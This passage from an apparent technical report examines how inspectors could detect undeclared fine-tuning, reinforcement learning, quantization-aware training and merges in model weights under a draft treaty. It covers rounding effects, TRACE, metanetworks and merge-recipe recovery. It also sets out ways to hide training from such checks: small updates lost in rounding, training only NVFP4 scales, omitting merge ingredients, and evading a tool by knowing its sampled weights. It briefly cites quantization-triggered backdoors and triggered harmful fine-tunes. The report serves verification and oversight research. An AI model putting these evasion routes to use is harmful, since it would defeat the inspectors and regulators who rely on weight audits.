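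Altaf used the same reasoning to check ordinary fine-tunes. Rounding alone can't produce a direction stronger than the largest singular value of the rounding errors, so Altaf simulated those errors and counted how many of each delta's directions were above this floor. In nine of the twelve released pairs where the check was possible, 91 to 100 per cent of the directions were above it. The share was 78 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and for two later stages of OLMo 2 it was 13 per cent (preference training) and 3 per cent (reinforcement learning). Those two OLMo 2 updates were less than 0.5 per cent of the size of the weights, and much of each delta is rounding error.

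### The claim that reinforcement learning is sparse

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models with their parents. They found that reinforcement learning, in which they included preference training, had left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning had left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the deltas had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of full rank by counting. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains only a small subnetwork, mainly because the training data resemble what the model would already have written.

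Later work has shown that much of this effect comes from measurement, rounding and the size of the training steps. If it were a general property of reinforcement learning, it would be very useful to an inspector, because a delta with 80 per cent exact zeros is easy to recognise.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is too loose for small weights. Below about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that, so a weight of 0.0005 could move two steps on the grid and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight, which in effect tests whether the two stored values are identical. Even by this test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, far more than supervised fine-tuning.

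The researchers then raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and most of the sparsity disappeared. If reinforcement learning left most weights alone, larger steps would have changed the same few weights by more. The weights had been receiving updates all along, but those updates were too small to register in BF16.

### How BF16 hides training

Small updates can disappear in two ways, and they have different consequences for an inspector.

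If the training software keeps a 32-bit master copy, a stored weight stays the same only when its total change during training is too small to register in BF16. Longer training or larger steps will therefore change more of the stored weights. Miahi and Belilovsky found that learning rates above about 0.000005 made their reinforcement learning unstable, which helps explain why the sparsity is common even though it isn't inherent to the method.

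Without a higher-precision master copy of the weights, rounding can erase each small update, so a weight can stay exactly where it started even after a thousand steps in the same direction. In Altaf's discarded first runs, 77 to 98 per cent of the weights were unchanged, so even supervised fine-tuning can produce a delta as sparse as any from reinforcement learning. When Altaf switched to 32-bit weights, the share of unchanged weights fell to about one in 100,000.

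Altaf's mistake is common. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied models that control robots and found that 9 of 12 open training codebases had a default or documented recipe with no master copy. Without one, a typical update at a learning rate of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004. In Singh's own runs without a master copy, rounding had erased at least 79 per cent of the updates to BF16 weights at every check. Singh also sampled 40 supervised fine-tunes that other people had published. A median of 22 per cent of the sampled weights were identical to the base model's, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model trained from scratch.

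The rounding rule also matters. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) examines software that rounds each weight up or down at random, with the closer grid value more likely. If a master weight has moved a tenth of the way to the next grid value, ordinary rounding never changes the stored weight, but random rounding changes it one time in ten. The paper reports that weights stuck on the BF16 grid slow down reinforcement learning, and that switching to FP16, which has a finer grid, reduces the problem. Laboratories therefore have a good commercial reason to adopt methods that would make their deltas less sparse, even if they have no intention of deceiving an inspector.

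*The Path Not Taken* disputes that rounding is the whole explanation. The researchers compared five models that different teams had trained from the same parent by reinforcement learning, using different data and algorithms. In one layer they examined closely, about 58 per cent of the positions that changed in either of two models had changed in both, whereas random changes would have given roughly 43 per cent. The changes occurred more often in small weights and less often in the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. When the researchers rotated the weights of certain layers without altering what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level.

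The training software in these experiments kept its running totals in 32 bits, so the researchers conclude that updates tend to fall in particular places because of the parent model, and that BF16 only makes this pattern easier to see. This is plausible, but rounding alone would produce some of the overlap, since small weights are the easiest to change in every run and the random baseline doesn't allow for this. Either way, the positions are better evidence about the parent than about the training. An inspector could use them as supporting evidence if earlier reinforcement-learning runs from the same parent were available for comparison.

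### What rounding and merging would look like

Altaf did not measure merged or coarsely quantized models, so the entries for those operations in the table below are based mainly on arithmetic. The other entries come from the measurements above.

| Operation | Weights left exactly unchanged | Shape of the delta |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding to 4 bits | Almost none | Close to noise |
| Average or sum of fine-tunes | Usually few | Similar to a fine-tune |
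| TIES or DARE merge | Often half or more | Similar to a fine-tune, or close to noise after heavy deletion |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Usually under a quarter, but up to 98% without a master copy | A few strong directions and a long tail |
| LoRA | Depends on the size of the update | A sharp drop after a set number of directions |
| Reinforcement learning | 36 to 92% | A few strong directions, with rounding obscuring many of the others |

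Plain quantization is the easiest operation to tell apart from training. Its errors depend on where each weight falls between two grid values, so they have almost no common pattern, and the stable rank of the delta should be near the value for noise. In Altaf's instruction fine-tune, the strongest direction's share of the delta's squared size was seven times what it is in noise. A delta like that would still be detectable among rounding errors up to about two and a half times its own size. If the rounding errors were 8 per cent of the size of the weights, as in the 4-bit example, the update would have to be at least 3 per cent to be detectable. Most of the instruction-tuned releases Altaf measured were well above this, at 6 to 13 per cent, but Qwen2.5-1.5B was at 1.2 per cent, and the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 was at 0.3 per cent.

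GPTQ quantizes weights so that their errors offset one another, which could give the delta some structure even without fine-tuning. The inspector would then need a baseline made by running GPTQ on the same parent, rather than random noise.

Merges are much harder to tell apart from training, because the strong directions of the task vectors carry over into the merged delta. Altaf found that updates from different kinds of data point in almost unrelated directions, with most cosines between 0.001 and 0.006. Adding three such updates of equal size triples the total squared size but may hardly strengthen the strongest direction, so the stable rank could rise to as much as three times that of each update. A stable rank of 9.7 per cent could therefore reach 29 per cent, almost the same as that of the official instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B.

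Task vectors can also overlap much more than this. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) merged specialised versions of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, and the task vectors had an average cosine of 0.45. However, they measured each vector from the same fine-tuned model. Subtracting a common model gives otherwise unrelated differences a cosine of about 0.5, so most of this overlap may come from the choice of starting point.

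Merging can also produce updates as sparse as those from reinforcement learning. TIES is commonly set to keep the largest 20 per cent of entries in each task vector, as Khan and colleagues did. If three task vectors are merged and their largest entries fall in independent places, 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the weights would stay exactly as they were in the base model. DARE with three task vectors and a deletion rate of 90 per cent would leave 73 per cent unchanged. Both figures are in the middle of the range for reinforcement learning.

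DARE may also hide the strong directions. If it deletes 90 per cent of the delta's entries at random and multiplies the rest by ten, the delta's total squared size grows about tenfold, and nine tenths of the new total is random scatter. A direction that held 4.2 per cent of the squared size would then hold about 0.4 per cent, below the noise in Altaf's measurements.

The size of the weight changes can sometimes distinguish these cases. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialist models made by reinforcement learning into one model without further training. It reports that reinforcement learning had moved the specialists' weights by about one BF16 step.

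*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* also notes that the combined update is not made of whole steps, and reports storing the result in 32 bits to avoid distorting it. Fractional steps in such a file would point to merging. Saving the merge in BF16 rounds every change to a whole number of steps, which removes this clue. The large, scattered changes left by DARE would still look different from a reinforcement-learning delta in which most of the changed weights had moved by one step.

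### Comparing directions with known training runs

The direction of a delta is a better guide to what the model learned than its shape, which reveals little. Altaf trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different samples of Wikipedia that had only 1 per cent of their text in common. Their deltas had a cosine of 0.08, far above the value of around 0.0005 that is typical of two random deltas for a matrix with 4 million weights. An inspector could therefore fine-tune the registered parent on likely kinds of data and check whether an unexplained residual points in the same direction as the resulting deltas.

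Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built a tool on this idea, called TRACE. It estimates how closely an update resembles training that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. The auditor starts from a trusted copy of the parent and makes three sets of reference models from it: some trained to comply with harmful requests, some trained to refuse them, and some trained on ordinary tasks. TRACE averages the deltas of the harmful set into one reference, C, and those of the two harmless sets into another, N. It then looks for the mixture of the two that best fits the unknown delta:

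ΔW ≈ γ_C C + γ_N N, with neither coefficient below zero

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). If the best fit has coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.25.

On four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the TRACE score correlated almost perfectly with the share of harmful examples in the training data. In the most informative test, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts and changed only whether the model learned to comply or refuse. A randomly chosen model trained to comply scored higher than a randomly chosen model trained to refuse about 99 per cent of the time. TRACE therefore responds to what the model learned to do, not just to the presence of harmful text.

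Four reference models of each kind were enough for two of the parents and eight for the other two, so an auditor would need 12 to 24 short training runs for each parent, which takes little compute for models of this size. A more serious limitation is that the reference models' training has to resemble the training in question. When Bao and colleagues tested models with a hidden trigger that switched on harmful behaviour, the original score ranked them correctly only 23 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Adding reference models with the same kind of trigger raised this to 72 per cent.

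TRACE also assumes that the model has been fine-tuned, and its score can't establish this. A copy that has only been quantized has a delta close to noise, so both coefficients would be near zero, but dividing one tiny number by another could still give any score between 0 and 1. The coefficients themselves would be more useful for an inspection than their ratio, because they show whether the residual points towards known training at all. Bao and colleagues did not test quantized or merged models, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

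### Detecting fine-tuning without the parent

Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, tried to detect fine-tuning from a single file. They trained 4,000 very small language models on Shakespeare, then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia, applying LoRA to a random selection of matrices in each. They trained a metanetwork, a neural network that takes another network's weights as input, to identify the fine-tuned models. They represented each model as a graph so that reordering its hidden units would not affect the answer.

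The best version was right 86 per cent of the time, while networks that read the weights as a plain list did no better than guessing. In a second test, the metanetwork had to identify which of a model's weights fine-tuning had updated. It classified 95 per cent of the weights correctly, compared with about 76 per cent for always answering "no update".

This is the closest thing to a mark of training that can be detected without comparing a model to its parent. But the models had only 3 to 5 million weights, and Wolanowsky and colleagues describe the tests as small-scale stand-ins for real audits. The change from Shakespeare to Wikipedia is also much larger than in most fine-tuning. An accuracy of 86 per cent would be far too low for screening. If 10 of 1,000 registered models had hidden fine-tuning and the error rate were the same for both groups, the metanetwork would catch about 9 of them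 and wrongly flag nearly 140 others.

An inspector who has the parent model can find the changed matrices by subtraction, without a classifier. A classifier would be more useful if it could distinguish fine-tuning from quantization, pruning and merging, but the metanetwork only had to separate fine-tuned models from untouched ones.

### Positive evidence and its limits

Training sometimes leaves positive evidence. If a laboratory declares plain rounding but the residual has a few directions far stronger than rounding could produce, those directions are evidence of training. A drop in strength after exactly 16 directions, or a clear match with reference fine-tunes from the same parent, would strengthen the case considerably.

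If the laboratory declares a merge, the same evidence is expected, because the merge's ingredients came from training. The inspector must subtract the declared ingredients in the right proportions, then look for strong directions in what is left. If the ingredients and proportions are correct, any training still visible is undeclared.

A residual that looks like noise is much weaker evidence in the laboratory's favour. A short run of reinforcement learning can change the weights by less than the rounding errors in an 8-bit file, and no measure of rank or sparsity will reliably detect changes that small. An inspector can therefore sometimes prove from the weights that training took place, but can't rule it out by failing to find it.

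## Can training hide in a quantized model?

Weights that fit a 4-bit grid perfectly don't rule out training, which could have happened before the rounding or taken the rounding into account. Whether an inspector would notice the training depends on what they measure and how large the training's effect is compared with the rounding steps.

### Where rounding and light training overlap

modelDNA labelled Nous-Hermes-Llama-2-7B, a light fine-tune, as a quantized copy, which shows how similar rounding and light training can look. Bin Adil and Aamir trace the error to a rule that treats a model as a converted copy of its parent when their number formats differ and their cosine similarity is above 0.999. Here the parent was in FP16, the fine-tune was in BF16, and the cosine was 0.9998. At 4 bits and below, the tool tends to make the opposite error, labelling a plain quantized copy as a fine-tune,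 with a note that it may be either.

A short calculation explains the confusion. Suppose the delta is r times as long as the parent's list of weights and at right angles to it, which is roughly true of both rounding errors and fine-tuning. Then

cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²) ≈ 1 − r²/2

The cosine therefore depends only on the delta's length. The table combines figures from earlier sections with this formula:

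| Change to the parent | Size of the delta (r) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to BF16 | about 0.15% | 0.999999 |
| Nous-Hermes fine-tune | about 2% | 0.9998 |
| 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B | about 6.3% | 0.998 |
| Most instruction-tuned releases measured by Altaf | 6 to 13% | 0.998 to 0.992 |

Rounding and fine-tuning overlap in the table, and the cosine is even less useful when a model has been through both. If Mistral-7B were given a fine-tune as light as Nous-Hermes and then compressed to 4 bits, the combined delta would be √(6.3² + 2²), or about 6.6 per cent. The cosine would fall from 0.9980 for compression alone to 0.9978, and a slightly different 4-bit recipe could easily change it by more.

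The delta itself contains much more information. In the Nous-Hermes case, its length alone would have been enough, since 2 per cent is about thirteen times what conversion to BF16 can produce. The conversion also can't change any single weight by more than about 0.4 per cent of its size.

For a 4-bit file, the inspector can round the parent in the declared way and count the codes that differ. A fine-tune of 2 per cent moves the typical weight by about 0.016 standard deviations. The 4-bit rounding step used earlier is 0.27 standard deviations, so the chance that a weight crosses a rounding boundary is about 0.016 / 0.27, or 6 per cent. That is at least thirty times the detection floors that Liu and Tsai measured. A fine-tune too small to detect with the cosine would therefore be obvious in the codes, provided the inspector knows the rounding recipe.

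### Why small updates disappear on export

Some training changes the weights much less than this. Whether such a small change survives rounding depends on where the weights start.

If ten weights are spaced evenly from 0.111 to 0.129 and the rounding grid has a step of 0.02, all of them round to 0.12. If training then raises each weight by 0.002, nine still round to 0.12, but the largest reaches 0.131 and rounds to 0.14. The sum of the ten weights rises by 0.02 with or without rounding, but with rounding the whole change is in one weight.

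*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) uses a measure that expresses this. With d for the delta before rounding and d_Q for the difference between the two models after both are rounded, it is

⟨d_Q, d⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products. In the example the result is 1, so the update survives in full along its original direction, with a good deal of scatter added.

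Now suppose that all ten weights start at exactly 0.12 because somebody has already rounded the model. If training raises each weight by 0.002 to 0.122, they all round back to 0.12 and the measure is 0. The file is unchanged, so the training has no effect on the model.

This happens when a developer fine-tunes a released model and saves the result in the release's own format. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured the loss at Abacus.AI, a company that publishes fine-tuned open models. They started from Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, and trained a small LoRA update to improve its work as a coding agent. NVIDIA also publishes a compressed release, which keeps some parts in 8 bits and others in NVFP4, its 4-bit format. The table gives the share of the update's length that plain rounding removes when somebody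 adds the same update to each release:

| Part of the model | BF16 release | Compressed release |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 66% | 88% (8-bit) |
| Input matrices of the Mamba layers, an alternative to attention | 68% | 92% (8-bit) |
| Shared experts, which process every token | 63% | 100% (4-bit) |
| All adapted parts | 66% | 93% |

The update moved the median weight by 1.5 per cent of a BF16 rounding step, and only 2.6 per cent of the weights moved the half step needed to reach a new value. These weights account for about a third of the update's original length because rounding moves each of them a whole step.

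The part of the update that survives also matches the original poorly. The cosine similarity between them was 0.26 in BF16, because small weights change more easily, whether or not they matter more to the model.

Rounding to a 4-bit format can erase even a larger update. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, already stored in the 4-bit format NVFP4, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Accuracy was 93.0 per cent with the update kept separate, but fell to 55.6 per cent after they added the update to the weights and rounded again. If the 4-bit format can already represent a model's weights exactly, rounding a slightly altered copy usually restores the original weights.

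### The Abacus.AI experiment

Sandha and colleagues put the release's rounding inside the training loop rather than making the update larger, because they wanted to change the model's habits without disturbing the rest of it. At each step, the software rounded the updated weights exactly as the final export would and measured the model's errors with those rounded weights. The update still lost about two thirds of its length, but the training now improved the part that survived rounding.

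The training data were excerpts from 1,590 successful coding sessions by a stronger model. The finished BF16 release differed from NVIDIA's by 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ of the length of the adapted weights, or about 0.003 per cent. The difference is roughly a fiftieth of the error that rounding a model to BF16 introduces, and about two thousandth of the delta of a typical instruction-tuned release. The cosine between the adapted matrices and their parent's would be about 0.9999999995.

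The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model has to complete by typing commands into a computer:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Relative change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's model, NVIDIA's reported score | 60.7 | none |
| NVIDIA's model, tested by Abacus.AI | 63.3 | none |
| Ordinary LoRA, rounded after training | 63.5 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LoRA trained with the rounding in the loop | 69.1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

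The headline gain is 8.4 points, from 60.7 to 69.1. A fairer comparison, with the base model in the same test setup, gives a gain of 5.8 points, or about five more tasks. Scores on four other coding benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 2.7 points, and no general-ability score fell by more than 0.4 points.

The ordinary LoRA run is the most informative part for an inspector. It used the same data in the same order, and after rounding, its weights matched the other model's on every summary measure. In each model, about 2.6 per cent of the weights had changed, and 34 per cent of the trained update's length remained, with a cosine of 0.26. One model had gained almost nothing and the other was clearly better, but an inspector with only these figures could not have told which was which.

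A larger change also did not mean a larger effect. Later checkpoints from the successful run had moved further from the parent but did worse. On a subset of 67 tasks, the released checkpoint solved 52.5 on average, while the last one, which had moved about 40 per cent further, solved 49. The last checkpoint was evaluated only once, so the drop may partly be chance.

Sandha and colleagues tested one base model, which was already competent at these tasks. After fine-tuning, it repeated failed steps less often and was right more often when it declared a task finished. These are changes in habit, and the result doesn't show that such a small delta could teach a model a substantial new skill.

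### The compressed release

Abacus.AI trained a second model from NVIDIA's compressed release. A first attempt with the same settings barely changed the model, and no 4-bit code in the shared experts had changed when the team stopped the run. To change a code, an update has to move a weight by half the gap between neighbouring NVFP4 values, and even the largest updates in the shared experts were typically less than 1 per cent of that distance. The team then left the 4-bit weights alone and trained parts that NVIDIA keeps in 8 bits or BF16, with larger training steps for the 8-bit parts.

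The released model differed from NVIDIA's by 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the adapted parts. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 62.8 to 64.0, a gain small enough to be noise. Its overall score on LiveBench 2.0, a broader set of tests, rose from 46.5 to 50.3. Coding rose from 61.3 to 72.2, while research fell from 70.9 to 67.8. Abacus.AI, which runs LiveBench, trained the model partly on retired questions from the benchmark's earlier version, though the new version's coding tasks use a different codebase.

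People would normally call this a 4-bit model, and its 4-bit weights are all identical to NVIDIA's. An inspector who tested only those weights would find that they fit the grid perfectly and had not changed. The check also has to cover the parts stored in other formats, whose finer grids can hold smaller updates.

### Which checks would catch a change this small

Abacus.AI did this work openly. It published both models, named the parent, and left everything except the adapted weights byte for byte the same. Anyone can subtract NVIDIA's BF16 release from the new one and find about 130 million changed weights among the 5.09 billion in the adapted parts. If a laboratory declared the new model an unchanged copy, this simple comparison would reveal the changes.

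Hidden training is harder to detect from the weights if somebody compresses the model afterwards. Suppose a laboratory made an equally small change to a registered BF16 model, then compressed it to 4 bits and declared only the compression. By the same calculation, the change would alter at most about 0.002 per cent of the 4-bit codes, or fewer than 100,000 in 5 billion, ignoring any effect on the scales. That is a tenth of the lowest detection floor that Liu and Tsai found, so a statistical test would probably miss the change, although exact re-derivation would still detect it.

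It isn't clear that such a change would still have any effect after the second rounding, and nobody seems to have tested this. The Abacus.AI model improved because its training used the same rounding as the final file, and the ordinary LoRA run suggests that a delicate change can lose its effect when the rounding differs. It would be unwise for an inspectorate to count on the change being harmless or to assume that every tiny discrepancy conceals a better model.

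Training can also change only the scales and leave the 4-bit codes as they were. Li and colleagues propose this method so that a fine-tuned model keeps its accuracy when exported. NVFP4 gives every block of 16 weights its own scale. If a block's scale rises from 0.040 to 0.044, the codes 1.5 and 3 stand for 0.066 and 0.132 instead of 0.060 and 0.120. Every weight is still on a valid grid, and about 90 per cent of the file's bytes are identical to the parent's.

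To find this kind of training, the inspector has to compare the scales as well as the codes. If the registered parent is the 4-bit model, any changed scale is visible at once. If the parent is a BF16 model, the inspector must work out which scales the declared recipe would have chosen. That requires the exact software, because Li and colleagues compared several NVFP4 quantizers and found that no two gave outputs that matched bit for bit.

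The Abacus.AI fine-tune was also too small to need approval under the draft treaty. Nemotron 3.5 Super uses about 12 billion of its weights for each token, and the training up to the released checkpoint covered roughly 140 million tokens. This comes to about 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the approval threshold, so a laboratory that hid a similar fine-tune would be guilty of a false declaration and probably nothing more.

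### Compression that involves learning

So far, compression has meant rounding a finished model. Developers often train the rounded model further to recover the accuracy lost in rounding, and they still call the whole process quantization.

Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, compare two ways to do this at NVIDIA. *Quantization-aware training* gives the rounded model the same kind of task as ordinary fine-tuning, such as predicting the next token of example answers. *Quantization-aware distillation* has the rounded model imitate the original. For an input x, it minimises

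D_KL = Σ_y p_teacher(y|x) × log( p_teacher(y|x) / p_student(y|x) )

where the sum covers every possible next token y, the teacher is the original model, and the student is the rounded one. This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

Xin and colleagues applied both methods to an NVIDIA model with 49 billion weights, using about 300 million tokens:

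| Version of the model | KL divergence from the original | Error in predicting example answers | Score on a 2025 mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, BF16 | 0 | 0.408 | 46.0 |
| Plain rounding to NVFP4 | not reported | not reported | 32.3 |
| Quantization-aware training | 0.311 | 0.408 | 41.5 |
| Quantization-aware distillation | 0.004 | 0.416 | 45.6 |

A model compressed with quantization-aware training matched the original's prediction error but gave noticeably different answers. Xin and colleagues write that the training is "effectively acting as an additional post-training stage". It lowered the performance of models that owed much of their skill to reinforcement learning more than plain rounding did. One such model scored 63.5 on the same contest before compression, 58.7 after plain rounding, 46.1 after quantization-aware training and 62.0 after distillation.

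Distillation is therefore closer to compression, since its purpose is to reproduce an existing model. But it is still gradient-based training on up to 6 billion tokens, and it changes the weights in ways that rounding doesn't explain. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) measured this for 4-bit compression combined with fine-tuning. The fine-tuning moved the weights 19 per cent further from the original but brought the attention layers' output 33 per cent closer, so a copy can have a larger residual and still be more faithful.

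An inspector can measure the KL divergence between the declared parent and the child. A value like 0.311 would be a strong sign that the child had learned something other than how to imitate the parent. A value like 0.004 is reassuring about the model as a whole, but an average can hide a narrow change. In the Abacus.AI experiment, training raised the log-probability of the desired actions by only about 0.0005 per token in the later part of the run. This is a different measure from KL divergence, but it suggests that a useful change could easily fit within the differences that distillation alone leaves.

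The parent of Abacus.AI's second model had also been through this process. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA rounded the BF16 model and then distilled it for 200 iterations. Preparing a rounded version took about 27 GPU-hours, while the distillation took about 2,000. In an early comparison, plain rounding kept a median of 97.7 per cent of the original's scores, and distillation raised this to 99.2 per cent. An inspector who only rounded the BF16 model would get files that don't match NVIDIA's compressed release, even though NVIDIA has described the process publicly and done nothing wrong.

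Compression can also pass on new learning. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA turned the same 120-billion-weight model into one that fits in the memory of a personal computer. The team first removed parts of the network, leaving 74 billion weights, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original on 120 billion tokens. After more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they rounded most of the weights to about 2 bits and trained the rounded model by distillation on 26 billion tokens. They then distilled for another 10 million tokens from a newer teacher that had undergone further reinforcement learning.

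That last stage was very short, but it was meant to give the compressed model a more efficient way of working than the first teacher had. The extra reinforcement learning was not run on the 2-bit model, but it still changed that model's weights. A declaration of "2-bit compression" would be true but would leave this out. The declaration would need to name every teacher, and the inspector would need to know how each had been trained.

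Whether these methods count as training depends on the wording of the rule. Both kinds of quantization-aware learning use gradients, so the draft treaty would cover them, whatever the developer calls them. An agreement that simply permitted "compression" would probably allow both, along with the transfer of anything a teacher model had learned since registration.

The computing involved can be large enough for this to matter. By the usual approximation, the first imitation stage for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt took close to 10²² operations, including the parent's calculations. That is about the threshold at which the draft treaty requires approval and monitoring. The 2-bit distillation added perhaps a fifth as many operations.

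An agreement could exempt only gradient-free compression from notice, and re-derivation would then be the natural check. It could permit distillation from a registered teacher if the laboratory keeps a training transcript. This would apply the training rules to some honest compression, but otherwise laboratories could do some training without declaring it.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows that somebody can prepare a source model so that its behaviour changes after honest quantization. No check of the quantization step detects this, even when the compression is plain rounding and the inspector reproduces it exactly.

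## Can a merge conceal a trained ingredient or a later fine-tune?

A laboratory has more places to hide training in a merge than in a quantized copy, because a merge has several source models. The laboratory could train one of the ingredients before the merge, leave an ingredient out of its declaration, or fine-tune the merged model afterwards. An inspector can often detect an omitted ingredient or a later fine-tune by looking for the part of the merged weights that the declared ingredients don't explain. This doesn't work if the laboratory trained a declared ingredient before the merge, because that ingredient's weights already include the training.

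### Solving for the proportions

Suppose the inspector has a merged model and all the models that supposedly went into it. If the merge is a weighted sum, the merged weights y satisfy

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

where x₀ is the base model, the other x's are fine-tuned versions of it, and the α's are the unknown proportions. With billions of positions and only a few unknowns, the obvious method is least squares, which picks the α's that make the total squared error smallest.

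Bin Adil and Aamir report that this fails in practice because the models are too similar. The cosine similarity between fine-tuned versions of one base is usually 0.99 or more. At 0.99, moving a tenth of the mixture from one model to another changes the merged weights by only about 1.4 per cent of their length. Almost all of y comes from the base model, and each x accounts for that part about equally well, so a small disturbance can change the α's a lot.

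Their remedy is to require that the proportions add up to 1. They do so in any average, and also in task arithmetic if the base model counts as an ingredient. Then α₀ = 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + …), and substituting this into the first equation gives

y − x₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

where each βᵢ is the proportion of one fine-tuned model. Subtracting the base leaves only the task vectors, which usually point in fairly unrelated directions and are much easier to tell apart.

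Suppose a model has three weights and the task vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). Merging them at 0.6 and 0.4 moves the base by (0.6, 0.4, 0.8). The inspector can get the proportions from the first two positions and check them on the third, where 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

Now suppose the laboratory fine-tunes the merged model, changing it by a further (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The inspector sees a total difference of (0.4, 0.5, 0.9). The later change is at right angles to both task vectors, so the best fit is still 0.6 and 0.4, and the whole change remains as a residual of length √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.245.

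A later change that points partly along a task vector is harder to detect. If the change were (0.1, 0, 0.2), the fit would give 0.7 and 0.4 with no residual. Holding the declared proportions fixed at 0.6 and 0.4 would leave a residual of 0.224, so an inspector who knows those proportions should use them instead of fitting new ones. Fitting seems to hide little of a real fine-tune, however. Altaf's two Wikipedia fine-tunes had a cosine of 0.08, so a fit that included one of them would absorb less than 1 per cent of the other's squared size.

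Similar ingredients also make the proportions less certain. If two task vectors have a correlation of ρ, errors in the fitted proportions grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). The factor is 1.12 for the average cosine of 0.45 that Khan and colleagues measured, but 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95. Above that level, modelDNA warns that the data barely determine how much of the mixture came from each model.

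### Tests against known recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested their method on models whose makers had published the exact recipe. One was NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, which combines two fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B by SLERP, a method that interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. For models this similar, the arc and the line are almost the same. The proportions of the two models varied from layer to layer, in opposite directions for the attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices.

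When the tool fitted each layer separately, its estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the published proportions for attention and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices. The largest error for attention was 0.048. The only visible error for the feed-forward matrices was in the first layer, where the two parents are nearly identical and almost any proportions would fit.

Monarch-7B was a harder case because its maker merged three models by DARE-TIES, which deletes entries at random and then applies the TIES sign vote. The published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Two of the task vectors had a correlation of 0.987, which made errors about six times as large, but with half a million weights sampled per type of matrix, every error was still 0.011 or less.

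The method can only divide a model among the candidates it is given. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. When the candidates were Monarch-7B and two decoys, the tool assigned all the weight to Monarch-7B. When the list contained older ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the tool put a weight of 0.44 on a grandparent. It did not label the model a merge, but someone who looked only at the proportions could have mistaken them for a merge recipe.

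*Stemma* tries to find the ingredients as well as their proportions, and its developer tested it on four merges with known parents:

| Merge method | Merges | True parents found | Average error in the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 1 | 100% | 0.0004 |
| SLERP | 1 | 100% | 0.027 |
| TIES | 2 | 58% | 0.126 |
| All | 4 | 79% | 0.070 |

Every parent the tool named was real, so its precision was 100 per cent. The developer accepted that it would miss some parents, because wrongly naming a model could harm its maker. An inspectorate looking for undeclared ingredients would rather accept some false matches than miss a parent, since the missed parent may be the model the laboratory left out. *Stemma* also allows only positive proportions, although people sometimes subtract a task vector to weaken a behaviour. modelDNA allows negative proportions and adds a note.

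These tests cover six merges in all, and none of the makers was trying to mislead anyone. They are good evidence that an inspector can recover ordinary recipes from the weights, but they provide little information about how often an inspector would be wrong across thousands of models. According to *Stemma direction model*, someone who knows which weights the tool samples can evade it. An inspector who has the complete files can avoid this problem by comparing every weight.

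### The evidence score

Least squares produces proportions for any model, whether or not it is a merge. modelDNA therefore also calculates how much better the mixture fits than any single candidate does:

score = 1 − (residual of the mixture / residual of the best single candidate)

A score of 0.78 means that the mixture removes 78 per cent of what the best single candidate leaves unexplained. Bin Adil and Aamir give these values:

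| Model | Score | At or above the threshold of 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact merge | near 1 | Yes |
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | 0.78 | Yes |
| Merge that somebody fine-tuned afterwards | about 0.4 | Yes |
| Fine-tune that shares a base with the candidates but is not a merge | about 0.25 | No |
| Monarch-7B, a documented DARE-TIES merge | 0.219 | No |

The threshold is meant to avoid mistaking ordinary fine-tunes for merges, since adding an irrelevant second candidate always improves the fit slightly by chance. It is sensible for that purpose, but it would give the wrong answer in the two most important cases if used to check for undeclared training, because the fine-tuned merge passes and the documented DARE-TIES merge fails.

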